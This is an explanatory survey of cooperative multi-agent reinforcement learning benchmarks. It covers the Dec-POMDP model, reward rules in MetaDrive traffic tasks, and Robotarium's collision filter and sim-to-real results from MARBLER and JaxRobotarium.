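# Benchmarks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: what MetaDrive, Robotarium, bimanual hand tasks and others measure, and where they disagree

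## How a cooperative multi-agent benchmark is built

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act well as a team. The agents may be cars, wheeled robots, a pair of robot hands or units in a video game. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are simulated tasks with fixed rules and scoring. A score depends on both the method and many decisions about how the task is set up.

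In one driving task, cars approach a four-way junction without traffic signals, and each must cross it and reach its destination without hitting another car or leaving its lane. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, ran this task in the driving simulator MetaDrive with teams of 4 to 48 cars. Each car is one agent. At every time step, it receives an observation containing: its own steering angle, heading, speed and distance to the lane boundaries; the relative positions and velocities of the nearest cars, measured by a simulated laser scanner; and the direction and distance of its destination. It then takes an action, which is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for braking or accelerating.

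The simulator advances by one step and gives each car a reward. The reward increases with progress along the lane and speed, and includes a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing or leaving the lane. A car that waits for another loses a little of the reward for progress and speed, but if neither waits, they may crash and be penalized. An episode is one run from start to finish, here at most 1,000 steps. A car's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the car has observed into an action. Training adjusts the policies over many episodes so that they collect more reward.

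### The formal model

The standard model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Partially observable" means that an agent's current observation leaves out part of the state, and "decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines a Dec-POMDP by nine components, listed below for the junction.

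- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, the four cars.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states. A state $s$ includes the position, speed, heading and destination of all four cars. An episode starts from a state drawn at random from an initial distribution.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to car $i$. The four choices together form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It depends on all four actions, since whether one car gets through depends on what the others do.
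- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations that car $i$ can receive.
- $O$ gives the probability of each joint observation, one per car, after action $\mathbf{a}$ has led to state $s'$. The limits of the laser scanner enter the model here.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

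Amato states the definition for finite sets and notes that it extends easily to continuous quantities such as a steering angle.

Car $i$ does not observe the state, so in general its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends on its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. The four local policies make up the joint policy $\pi$, and the team's objective is to find the joint policy with the largest expected discounted return:

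$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\mathcal{H}-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

The sum is the return of one episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over all the randomness in the starting state, the movements, the observations and the policies' choices. Discounting can greatly reduce the weight of late rewards. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, and at that value a bonus for arriving at step 300 counts for about a twentieth of the same bonus at the start.

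The junction does not quite fit the definition, because each car has its own reward. Lee and colleagues give car $i$ the mixture $r_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i^I + \lambda\,r_i^C$, where $r_i^I$ is the car's individual reward and $r_i^C$ is the sum of the individual rewards of the cars within communication range. With $\lambda = 0$, each car learns only from its own reward; a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the rewards of nearby cars. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview of older game and grid tasks, calls a task "cooperative" only if all agents get the same reward at every step, and "collaborative" if their goals align but their rewards differ. The junction is collaborative in that sense. The sum of the cars' rewards can be treated as $R$, and Lee and colleagues do state their goal as the team's total return, but a policy that is best for one car's mixture need not be best for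 the sum.

Histories help a policy act on information missing from the current observation. When a car briefly drops out of the scanner's list of nearest neighbours, a reactive policy, which uses only the current observation, can no longer account for it. A recurrent policy still can, because it keeps a memory of earlier observations. Amato points out that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than history-based ones, though they do well when the current observation contains the relevant information.

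The number of possible histories also makes the problem very large. In a toy version of the junction, each car can only go or wait, observes only "clear" or "blocked", and makes three decisions. A deterministic policy needs an action for every possible sequence of observations, which means one action before any observation, two after the first and four after the second. These seven binary choices give $2^7 = 128$ possible policies per car, or about 268 million joint policies for four cars. A fourth decision raises the number of joint policies above $10^{18}$. In the worst case, the effort of finding the best joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially with the number of decisions. However, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, found that success on popular benchmarks often does not require the history-based reasoning that the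 model describes.

### Training with more information than the agents will have

A simulator holds the full state at every step, so most methods take advantage of it through centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm may use every car's observations, actions, exact position and destination during training, but afterwards each car has to drive on its own observations. Amato says that nobody has formally defined the scheme, and takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available during training but not during execution.

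The two alternatives are fully decentralised learning, in which each car learns from its own observations and the reward, and fully centralised control, in which one controller receives all observations and steers all cars. Centralised control can perform better, but it requires communication at every step, and the number of joint actions it must choose from grows exponentially with the number of cars.

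Two of the seven methods that recur in the comparisons, MAPPO and IPPO, adapt PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can move in one update. The expectation comes from a value function, a second network that estimates the return still to come. MAPPO's value function takes in information from the whole team, while IPPO's takes in only one agent's own observations. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. Both methods use the value function only in training, so the finished policies run on local observations. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that IPPO could still match or beat methods with a joint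 value function on that benchmark, a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II where each agent controls one unit. IPPO's agents are not fully independent, because standard implementations let them all share one network, which is a form of centralised training.

Two others are based on Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is and then picks the best. *QMIX* (2018) gives each agent its own estimate and combines them through a mixing network that can use the full state during training. The combined estimate never falls when one agent's estimate rises, so the agents can each pick their own best action and together produce the joint action with the highest combined estimate. PQN is a simpler form of deep Q-learning, which normally keeps a large store of past experience and a second, slowly updated copy of the network for stability. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (*Simplifying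 Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, 2024) removed both and relied on normalisation inside the network and fresh data from many copies of the environment running in parallel.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) introduced the multi-agent transformer (MAT), which processes all agents' observations together and then chooses actions one agent at a time, taking the earlier choices into account. Four robots with five possible actions each have 625 joint actions, but choosing for one robot at a time means considering only 20 options. Each agent's action then depends on what the others observed and chose. As Amato notes, MAT therefore needs centralised execution, although people, including Lee and colleagues, often classify its execution as decentralised.

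The last two methods let agents send messages while they act. MAGIC learns when agents should communicate and with whom, and processes the messages with a graph network, which passes information along the links between agents. CommFormer builds on MAT and learns the communication links between agents together with the policies.

### From a simulator to a benchmark

A simulator provides only the physical rules. To turn it into a benchmark, a benchmark designer must also choose the task, the team size, what each agent observes, the reward, the training budget, the score and the number of random seeds.

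A task's name often encodes the first three. In Level-Based Foraging, a grid world where agents collect items that may take several of them to lift, "8x8-2p-3f" means an eight-by-eight grid with two agents and three items. Adding "sight=2" limits each agent's view to a five-by-five window instead of the whole map. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* therefore uses "task" to mean one specific configuration rather than the whole environment, so two papers can both report results on Level-Based Foraging without having a task in common.

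Agents learn from a reward, but the reader wants to know their score on the task, and agents can earn reward without scoring well. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small simulated wheeled robots on eight tasks and reported reward and score separately. On the warehouse task, robots trained with MAPPO earned an average reward of 3.9, about half the 8.0 earned with IPPO, but they made 0.0 deliveries per episode, compared with 1.7 for IPPO.

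The training budget is the number of simulated steps that a method may learn from, and it can affect results as much as the choice of method. On MMM2, one of the harder StarCraft maps, Yu and colleagues report a median win rate of 90.6% for one version of MAPPO trained on their full budget, to convergence or ten million steps. When trained for the same number of steps as a rival method, that version won 51.6%.

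Even a win rate can be summarized in different ways. Yu and colleagues played 32 evaluation games after each round of training, took the median of the last ten win rates as the result of each run, and reported the median over six runs. Another team might reasonably report the mean or the win rate of the best checkpoint.

Those six runs differ in their seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness. Researchers can estimate how much of a result is luck by repeating the training with new seeds, but not by playing more evaluation games with one trained policy. Yu and colleagues used ten seeds on one benchmark, six on two others and at least three on a fourth. Jain and colleagues trained five policies per method and tested each for 100 episodes. These samples are small given how much results vary between seeds. On the StarCraft map 6h vs 8z, for example, IPPO's median win rate over six seeds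 was 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 33.3 points.

### The four-simulator study

Because so many settings can vary, comparing a driving result from one laboratory with a robot-hand result from another reveals little about how driving differs from handling objects. The study by Lee and colleagues (the four-simulator study) makes it possible to compare the two by running the same six methods on ten tasks in four simulators, with four seeds each, for a total of 240 training runs.

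| Simulator | Tasks (number of agents) | Training steps | Measures besides reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, cars | Junction (8), parking lot (5) | 1 million | Success, safety |
| Robotarium, wheeled robots | Navigation (4), material transport (4) | 0.5 or 0.2 million | Safety; for transport, also material left over |
| MQE, four-legged robots | Narrow gate, sheep herding, seesaw (2 each) | 10 million | Success |
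| Bi-DexHands, robot hands | Door, bottle cap, throwing and catching two objects (2 each) | 10 million | Success |

For Robotarium, the paper gives 500,000 steps in its main text but 200,000 in its table of settings. Lee and colleagues record success on the hand tasks in increments of ten percentage points, so an average over four seeds can only change in increments of 2.5 percentage points.

Four of the six methods, MAPPO, MAT, MAGIC and CommFormer, already existed. The other two are variants of IWoL (interaction-world latent), the method the paper proposes. IWoL trains each agent to compress its observations into a short vector that also captures the hidden state and the relations between agents. In the explicit variant, Ex-IWoL, agents send each other messages during execution. In the implicit variant, Im-IWoL, agents exchange messages only during training, and each trained agent acts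 on its own observations.

To keep the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave every method the same extra information in training and the same kind of network for processing local observations, and they matched batch sizes and other common settings. This makes differences between methods within a task easier to interpret, but it also means that the study's version of MAPPO is modified and its scores may not match those of the original code. MAT and MAPPO are still not solving the same problem, because MAT uses the whole team's observations when it acts and MAPPO does not. Another reservation is that Lee and colleagues invented one of the methods and tried seven sizes for its vector on these testbeds, while the older methods kept the learning rates and network designs from their original papers.

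Methods can be compared across simulators by rank but not by raw reward, since 500 points at the junction and 500 points for opening a bottle have no common unit. The rankings differ from one simulator to another.

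## MetaDrive: many cars on one road, each with its own destination

Most team benchmarks give all agents one goal, but in MetaDrive every car has its own destination and earns its own reward. Li, Peng and colleagues built the simulator mainly to test whether a single learned driver can cope with roads it has never seen (*MetaDrive*, 2021). Much the same group designed the multi-agent tasks for a study of dense traffic, *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), in which they tried to produce realistic traffic from cars that each learn to reach their own goal.

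### Five tasks on a road that stays full

The roundabout task starts with 40 cars, which must merge into and leave a two-lane ring with four entrances. The signal-free intersection described earlier starts with 30 cars and allows U-turns. At the tollgate, 40 cars queue for booths, and each car fails if it doesn't stay in a booth for three seconds. In the bottleneck, 20 cars share a road that narrows in the middle. The parking lot has eight slots and ten cars. Some cars start inside and others on the surrounding roads, and they may reverse to make room for each other. Li and colleagues add a sixth task on randomly generated maps.

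These are only the starting numbers. When a car arrives, crashes or leaves the road, its episode ends and a new car appears immediately. For ten steps, or two seconds, the old car stays where it stopped as a solid obstacle, and hitting it counts as a crash. One accident can therefore cause several more, and the road can hold more cars than it started with.

The success rate is the number of cars that arrive divided by the number that appeared during the episode. Very slow cars could have a high success rate even though few of them get through, so Peng and colleagues also report efficiency, which is successes minus failures per unit of time, and the total number of failures.

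### One step of driving

At each step, a car receives its own state, its route and a laser-style reading of its surroundings. The reading has 72 values, one per direction. Each is the distance to the nearest obstacle as a fraction of the 50-metre range, so another car 20 metres away gives a value of 0.4. If the beams are evenly spaced around the car, they are 5 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 4.4 metres at full range, so a distant car seen head-on can fall between two beams.

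The reading contains distances but no speeds, so a reactive policy cannot tell from it whether another car is approaching or moving away. The version that Lee and colleagues use also includes the relative velocities of nearby cars. Neither version includes the other cars' destinations.

The car's own state and its two actions, steering and throttle or brake, are the same as in Lee and colleagues' version. The route is a string of checkpoints, about 50 metres apart, and the car observes the relative positions of the next ones. Once all the cars have acted, the simulator moves them and pays each one its reward:

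$$R = R_{\text{disp}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{term}}$$

$R_{\text{disp}}$ is the distance the car moves forward along its lane during the step, and $R_{\text{speed}}$ is its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. $R_{\text{term}}$ is zero until the car's last step, when it is +10 for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. The other two terms are zero on that step.

At 36 km/h, a car covers 2 metres in each 0.2-second step. If distance is measured in metres, it earns 2 for progress and 0.045 for speed, so nearly all of its reward is for progress. Li and colleagues also found the progress term to be the most important part of the reward. The −5 penalty for a crash cancels only about half a second of driving reward. A crash reduces the car's total reward mainly by ending its episode, so the car loses all later reward.

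### Mixed motives

Li and colleagues call this setting mixed-motive because each car is self-interested and its relationship to the others keeps changing. Two cars may compete for a gap and, a moment later, both benefit if one gives way.

The reward formula can put one car's interests in conflict with the group's. At a discount factor of 0.99, a car doing 36 km/h with 100 metres to go has a remaining return of about 87. Waiting one second for another car reduces that by about 4, while a crash reduces it by about 92. If waiting is safe, the car does better by pushing ahead whenever the risk of a crash is below roughly 4.6%. But the other car would also lose about 92 if it is in the same position, so pushing ahead improves the pair's combined return only when the risk is below about 2.3%. When the risk is between those two figures, the car increases its own expected return by pushing ahead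 but reduces the pair's.

Peng and colleagues see problems with both of the obvious ways to train such traffic. Cars that learn only from their own reward become aggressive, and cars that learn from the sum of all rewards may sacrifice themselves for the group, which is not how traffic behaves. Their method, Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), sits in between. It gives car $i$ a blend of its own reward $r_i$ and the average reward $r_i^N$ of the cars within a set radius, which was 10 metres in their experiments:

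$$r_i^C = \cos(\phi)\,r_i + \sin(\phi)\,r_i^N$$

The angle $\phi$ comes from social psychology, where it describes how much a person cares about others' outcomes. A car learns only from its own reward at 0° and only from its neighbours' rewards at 90°. A negative angle rewards it for their losses. In an early test on a simple roundabout, Peng and colleagues trained cars with random angles between 0° and 90°, then gave all of them the same angle. The cars succeeded most often when that angle was between the two extremes.

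Searching for the best angle by hand is laborious, so CoPO learns it. Each new car draws its angle from a normal distribution that starts with a mean of zero. After each round of driving, the algorithm updates the policy to increase the blended reward. It then estimates how a small change in the distribution's mean or spread would have altered that update, and how this would have affected the average reward of all cars on the road. Finally, it shifts the distribution in the direction that raises this average. The mean angle gradually increased during training, which put more weight on the neighbours' rewards.

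### The original success rates

Peng and colleagues compared CoPO with IPPO, in which each car learns from its own reward, and with a centralised-critic version, whose value function also receives the average observations and actions of cars within 10 metres. All cars shared one set of networks, and each method was trained with eight seeds for about a million steps, equal to 55 hours of traffic. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations.

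| Task | IPPO | Centralised critic | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 ± 2.0 | 64.3 ± 3.7 | 73.7 ± 3.7 |
| Intersection | 60.5 ± 5.8 | 67.7 ± 4.2 | 79.0 ± 4.2 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 ± 2.8 | 81.1 ± 3.1 | 86.1 ± 1.8 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 ± 3.8 | 67.4 ± 4.8 | 79.7 ± 2.9 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 ± 2.8 | 54.0 ± 4.7 | 65.0 ± 1.6 |

CoPO has the highest average in all five tasks, but its lead over IPPO is large only at the intersection, where it is 18 points. At the roundabout the lead is 3 points, which is within the spread between runs. Li and colleagues later got different figures on version 0.2.5 of the simulator. Giving the value function extra information helped at the intersection and hurt in the other four tasks. Peng and colleagues suspect it hurt because a car's neighbours change all the time, so the value function's input does too.

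They also trained IPPO directly on the average reward of all cars, and no car reached its destination in any of the five tasks. This is more likely a failure of learning than a fault in the objective, so it is not strong evidence against treating traffic as a team. Peng and colleagues derive that the cars' shares of this average add up to the population's total reward, so a population that did well on it would be doing well overall. But the average is hard to learn from because, with 40 cars on the road, each car's own reward makes up only a fortieth of it. Training on the neighbours' average alone worked better, with 66.8% success at the intersection, though only 6.3% in the parking lot.

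A high success rate may also depend on which other cars are on the road, because cars that train only with copies of themselves can learn habits that work only with those copies. When Peng and colleagues replaced a quarter of the cars at the tollgate with cars that follow fixed driving rules, success under IPPO fell from 82.9% to 43.6%, while success under CoPO barely changed. But in the parking lot, CoPO's success fell from 65.0% to 38.5% when they replaced three quarters of the cars.

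### Turning traffic into a team task

Later papers often present MetaDrive as a cooperative benchmark after changing the reward, the task or both. In *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) sum the cars' rewards into a single team reward, which fits the Dec-POMDP definition. They also use ten cars in every task, restrict the cars to a discrete set of actions and switch off respawning. In evaluation, an episode ends as soon as any car's run ends. Their methods are in the same family as QMIX, which splits a team's value into one part per agent, and the cars did learn. Splitting the value and using fewer cars both make it easier to trace a shared reward back to one car's driving, so this result does not contradict the zeros that Peng and colleagues found.

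*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) also treats the cars as cooperating to improve traffic as a whole. It keeps four of the original tasks and replaces the parking lot with a motorway-style ramp merge.

*COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original set-up, with respawning and 30 cars at the intersection. Each car maximises its own return plus the average reward of all cars on the road, and a separate value function estimates each part. For the shared part, the method subtracts an estimate that leaves out the car's own action, so the car gets credit only for what its action added. Across eight training seeds with 20 evaluation episodes each, 88.8% of cars trained with COIN crossed the intersection successfully, compared with 75.2% for CoPO and 70.0% for IPPO (60.5% in the original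 paper).

COIN builds on TD3, a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, while CoPO and IPPO build on PPO, so comparing COIN with them mixes two changes. A fairer comparison is with TD3 cars that learn only from their own reward. At the intersection, those cars reached 72.7%, and 21.8% of them collided, against 3.9% with COIN. The cooperative part of the method (the shared objective and its more elaborate value function) seems to matter a great deal there. At the bottleneck, changing the underlying algorithm did more than making the cars cooperate. The self-interested TD3 cars reached 87.9%, against 70.6% for CoPO, and COIN did about 8 points better than the TD3 cars.

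Lee and colleagues label MetaDrive both cooperative and competitive. They weight rewards as $(1-\lambda)$ times a car's own reward plus $\lambda$ times the sum of its neighbours' rewards. This rule resembles CoPO's but gives different rewards for identical driving. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, and a car and its three neighbours each earn 1 in a step. Lee and colleagues' rule gives the car 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0, while CoPO at 45° gives it 0.707 × 1 + 0.707 × 1 ≈ 1.41.

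The rules also weight the neighbours' rewards differently, which can change the best policy, whereas a difference in scale alone would not. At $\lambda = 0.5$, each neighbour's reward counts as much as the car's own, however many neighbours there are. At 45° in CoPO, the neighbours' average reward counts as much as the car's own, so with three neighbours, each one's reward counts a third as much as the car's own. The next table adds two cases to the example. In the first, the car waits and earns 0 while its neighbours earn 1 each. In the second, it pushes in and earns 1, one neighbour crashes and gets −5, and the other two earn 1 each. The four cars are the only ones on the road, and CoPO's average leaves out the car itself.

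| Reward rule | Used by | All earn 1 | Car waits | Car pushes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | IPPO | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Own and neighbours' average, at 45° | CoPO | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.0 |
| Own and neighbours' sum, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Lee and colleagues | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Own plus average of all cars | Zhang and colleagues | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Sum of all cars | Hazra and colleagues | 4.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

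Only the first rule gives the car a higher reward for pushing in. Under the others, the reward for waiting is higher by 0.25 to 5, and this margin can depend on how busy the road is. With 30 cars, Zhang and colleagues' rule gives 0.97 for waiting and 1.8 for pushing in, because averaging over all cars dilutes the effect of the crash. These are rewards for a single step, and the crash also removes a car that would have collected more reward later, but the incentive to cooperate is clearly weaker. So "cooperative MetaDrive" covers several problems, and average rewards from two papers are comparable only if both use the same rule.

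### How close it comes to real driving

MetaDrive models cars in fair detail, using the Bullet physics engine to simulate the chassis, wheels and joints. Users can vary properties such as wheel friction and suspension stiffness. Several other lightweight simulators instead move cars by a simple geometric formula. Li and colleagues saved computing power by making the graphics less realistic than those of simulators such as CARLA, which lets MetaDrive run 40 learning cars at 60 frames per second.

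The roads have no pedestrians or cyclists. The simulator allows sensor noise, but Peng and colleagues assumed accurate readings in their multi-agent experiments, while acknowledging that precise perception remains very hard for real vehicles. Accurate readings can still be incomplete, and Lee and colleagues found that success in the parking lot drops when cars can detect fewer of their neighbours.

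MetaDrive can also import roads and traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, and Li and colleagues used these in a test with a single learning car. They trained drivers with PPO on sets of one or more generated maps. Drivers trained on more maps arrived more often and crashed less on new generated maps, but did no better on 100 Waymo scenes. The researchers also trained drivers with a different algorithm, SAC, on 100 scenes, varying how many came from Waymo. A higher share of Waymo scenes gave better results on the Waymo test.

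The test isolates the part of the sim-to-real gap that comes from roads and traffic, because the Waymo scenes ran inside MetaDrive with the same physics and sensors. Even endless variety did not make up for that difference, because it was the wrong kind of variety. Only one car was learning, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on whether cooperation carries over to real roads. Zhang and colleagues did run learned trajectories outside the simulator, on mobile robots in a mock-up of an urban intersection, which they present as a demonstration.

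Even tests meant to use new generated maps can reuse training maps by mistake. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a study of a single car driving from camera images, reports a fault in how its held-out scenes were chosen. MetaDrive picks a scene by dividing the seed by the number of scenes, 100 by default, and taking the remainder. Seeds 10000 to 10019, meant for testing, therefore selected scenes 0 to 19, which were in the training set. The study gives corrected results with the number of scenes set to 10,000. By the rule as stated, though, the same seeds would still select scenes 0 to 19, so this change alone would not keep training scenes out of the test. Researchers who don't check which scenes their test seeds select may be measuring memorization of the training roads.

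### Maintenance and current use

Researchers still use MetaDrive. Lee and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and *Seeing Before Colliding* all reported results on it in 2026. It is less clear whether its makers still actively maintain it. As of November 2024, the latest code update on the GitHub page of metadriverse, the group behind the simulator, was from 25 October 2024. MetaDrive's package page, *An open-ended driving simulator with infinite scenes*, offers version 0.4.2.3 and still lists all five original multi-agent tasks and the generated maps.

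GPUDrive is a newer multi-agent driving simulator, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted in 2025. Its agents train on many recorded scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, the kind of data that helped in Li and colleagues' transfer test. Its developers supply a trained policy, for which they report 99% performance in the simulator. That figure is not comparable with the success rates above, because the roads, traffic and task all differ.

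## Robotarium: wheeled robots in simulation and in the laboratory

The Robotarium is a laboratory at Georgia Tech where researchers anywhere can run their code on small wheeled robots over the internet. Its founders built it for research on controlling groups of robots, and few people used it for machine learning at first. Two software layers, MARBLER (2023) and JaxRobotarium (2025), turned it into a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Researchers can use them to train a team in simulation and then run the same policies on the real robots.

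### The laboratory

*The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, an arena of 130 by 90 centimetres for up to 20 robots. Each robot cost about $60 to build, steered by turning its two wheels at different speeds, and recharged wirelessly from the arena floor. An overhead camera tracked the robots' positions. A year later, Georgia Tech (2017) opened a $2.5 million facility to outside researchers. *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019) reports that hundreds of users had run thousands of experiments there. By 2023 the arena measured 12 by 14 feet and had eight motion-capture cameras.

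A user writes a program, tests it in the Robotarium's simulator and uploads it. The laboratory runs the program on the robots and sends back data and video. In the 2016 version, the server first simulated each submission 50 times, with random errors in the robots' movements, starting positions and tracked locations. It estimated the damage from the energy that robots would lose in collisions. A program with a good enough safety score could run without the collision filter described below.

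The user's program, including every agent's policy, runs on the server, which steers the robots by sending them velocity commands over Wi-Fi. The 2016 robots had no distance sensors, because the server could work out from the tracked positions what each robot would have sensed. Messages between agents do not have to travel between robots. Execution in this laboratory is therefore decentralised only in that each policy receives limited information.

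### From an action to the wheels

At each decision in JaxRobotarium, a robot's policy receives an observation and picks an action from a short list. The software converts the action into a waypoint, such as a point a short way to the robot's left. A hand-written controller then calculates the forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ needed to get there. For wheels a distance $b$ apart, the left wheel's speed is $v - \omega b/2$ and the right wheel's is $v + \omega b/2$. A robot with wheels 10 centimetres apart that drives at 10 cm/s while turning left at one radian per second needs 5 cm/s on the left and 15 cm/s on the right.

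Before the robot moves, a filter checks the whole team's commands and changes any that could lead to a collision. The simulator then advances one small step, and the controller and filter run again. In the example settings that Jain and colleagues supply with the code, this cycle runs 30 times before the policy chooses its next action, about one second of driving at the original laboratory's update rate. Users can also let the policy output $v$ and $\omega$ directly, without waypoints or a controller.

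The filter is called a barrier certificate. In Pickem and colleagues' version, robot $i$ is a point at position $x_i$ with velocity $u_i$, and every pair of robots must stay at least a distance $D_s$ apart. For each pair, the filter computes

$$h_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 - D_s^2,$$

which is positive when the robots are far enough apart and zero at the limit. It then requires that

$$\frac{dh_{ij}}{dt} \ge -\gamma\, h_{ij},$$

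where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin $h_{ij}$ may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero. Many sets of velocities satisfy this condition, and the filter picks the set closest to what the controllers asked for. If $\hat{u}_i$ is the requested velocity of robot $i$, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_{u} \sum_i \lVert u_i - \hat{u}_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above for every pair.}$$

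JaxRobotarium and the Robotarium's original software use different solvers for this problem, so their answers may not match exactly.

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 10 cm/s each, with $D_s$ = 20 cm and $\gamma$ = 1 per second. At a distance $d$, the condition limits their closing speed to $(d^2 - D_s^2)/2d$. When they are 50 cm apart, the limit is 21 cm/s and their closing speed is 20 cm/s, so the filter does nothing. At 30 cm the limit is 8.3 cm/s, and each robot slows to about 4 cm/s. At 21 cm the limit is 1 cm/s, and at 20 cm both robots stop.

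When two robots drive toward each other, the filter slows both down rather than steering them around each other, because slowing is the smallest change that meets its condition. They end up face to face, and neither can move forward until a policy picks a different waypoint. Bad coordination therefore delays the team instead of causing a crash. Every collision count in Jain and colleagues' result tables is zero, so collisions do not distinguish the methods when the filter is on. A team that drives carelessly can still lose reward through delays, but so can a team that is merely slow.

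The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robots move as commanded. Emam and colleagues point out that real wheels slip and wireless packets get lost, and developed a version of the filter that allows for such disturbances.

### MARBLER: the first set of learning tasks

Before 2023, anyone who wanted to train policies for the Robotarium had to invent a task and write the low-level control code. In *MARBLER*, Torbati, Lohiya and colleagues (2023) connected the Robotarium's simulator to Gym, a standard interface for learning software, and supplied five tasks. They tested four methods on four of these tasks, with teams of four or six robots that could all communicate fully. Three of the methods, MAPPO, QMIX and VDN, use one network shared by all robots, and the fourth was QMIX with a separate network for each robot. VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' separate value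 estimates.

Torbati and colleagues trained every method with five seeds, picked the policy with the highest reward, and ran it for 100 episodes in simulation and 10 on the robots. The table gives the average reward in simulation, then on the robots.

| Task | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX | QMIX, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Capture Prey | 23.5 → 21.6 | 33.3 → 31.5 | 30.0 → 29.2 | 31.8 → 30.1 |
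| Warehouse | 36.6 → 35.1 | 28.7 → 26.2 | 27.4 → 26.9 | 1.8 → −3.2 |
| Material Transport | 4.5 → 3.8 | 5.2 → 5.7 | 3.6 → 3.7 | 2.1 → 1.8 |
| Arctic Transport | −7.2 → −7.9 | −7.0 → −7.9 | −7.1 → −12.2 | −11.3 → −18.5 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order on the robots as in simulation. VDN and QMIX swap places in the warehouse, as do MAPPO and QMIX in Arctic Transport, but both pairs were close in simulation. On this evidence, a researcher could choose a method in simulation and expect it to remain a good choice in the laboratory.

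MAPPO's win in the warehouse depends on its longer training, 25 million steps compared with 5 million for the other methods. At 5 million steps, VDN was ahead in every task. Torbati and colleagues speculate that methods like VDN, which learn the value of actions, may suit physical robots better than methods like MAPPO, which adjust the policy directly.

Safety carried over from simulation to real robots less well than reward did. Across 1,600 simulated episodes, no robots collided, and a robot left the arena in 11. The 160 episodes on real robots had 3 collisions and 7 exits from the arena. These counts are small, but each event affects the score because the real laboratory stops an episode as soon as robots collide or one leaves the arena. Most of the exits came from robots with separate networks.

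These tests used a strict version of the filter, which slows robots almost to a halt if they try to come within 20 centimetres of each other. Torbati and colleagues also trained VDN with settings close to the laboratory's defaults: a distance of 17 centimetres, gentler braking, and no penalty for collisions or for leaving the arena. In Predator Capture Prey, these robots had no collisions in 100 simulated episodes but collided in 3 of 10 real ones. If the true collision rates were the same, the chance that all three would fall among the ten real episodes would be less than one in a thousand. This is good evidence that, with these settings, robots collide more often in the laboratory than in the simulator.

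The test is weaker evidence that the stricter settings are safer. The strict version had no collisions in 10 real episodes, but with so few runs, a difference of three against none could easily be luck. The two versions also differed in the filter and the training penalties, so the test could not show which change mattered.

### JaxRobotarium: faster training and eight tasks

Torbati and colleagues needed 16,084 hours of processor time to train 80 policies, or about 200 hours each. Jain and colleagues rewrote the simulator in JAX, a programming library that can run many copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor. They report that this made training 20 times faster and simulation alone 150 times faster. A task must also run in the original simulator, because the laboratory's software requires it.

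JaxRobotarium has eight tasks. Four of them are new to the platform and adapt tasks that researchers already used elsewhere, such as Level-Based Foraging.

| Task | What the robots do |
|---|---|
| Navigation | Drive to their goals without blocking each other |
| Discovery | Robots that can sense targets guide others that cannot |
| Predator-Prey | Chase and tag a prey robot |
| Foraging | Collect items, some of which need several robots |
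| Warehouse | Carry loads between zones on opposite sides of the arena |
| RWARE | Fetch requested shelves in a warehouse |
| Arctic Transport | Fast scouts guide slower robots across ice and water |
| Material Transport | Empty two zones of material before time runs out |

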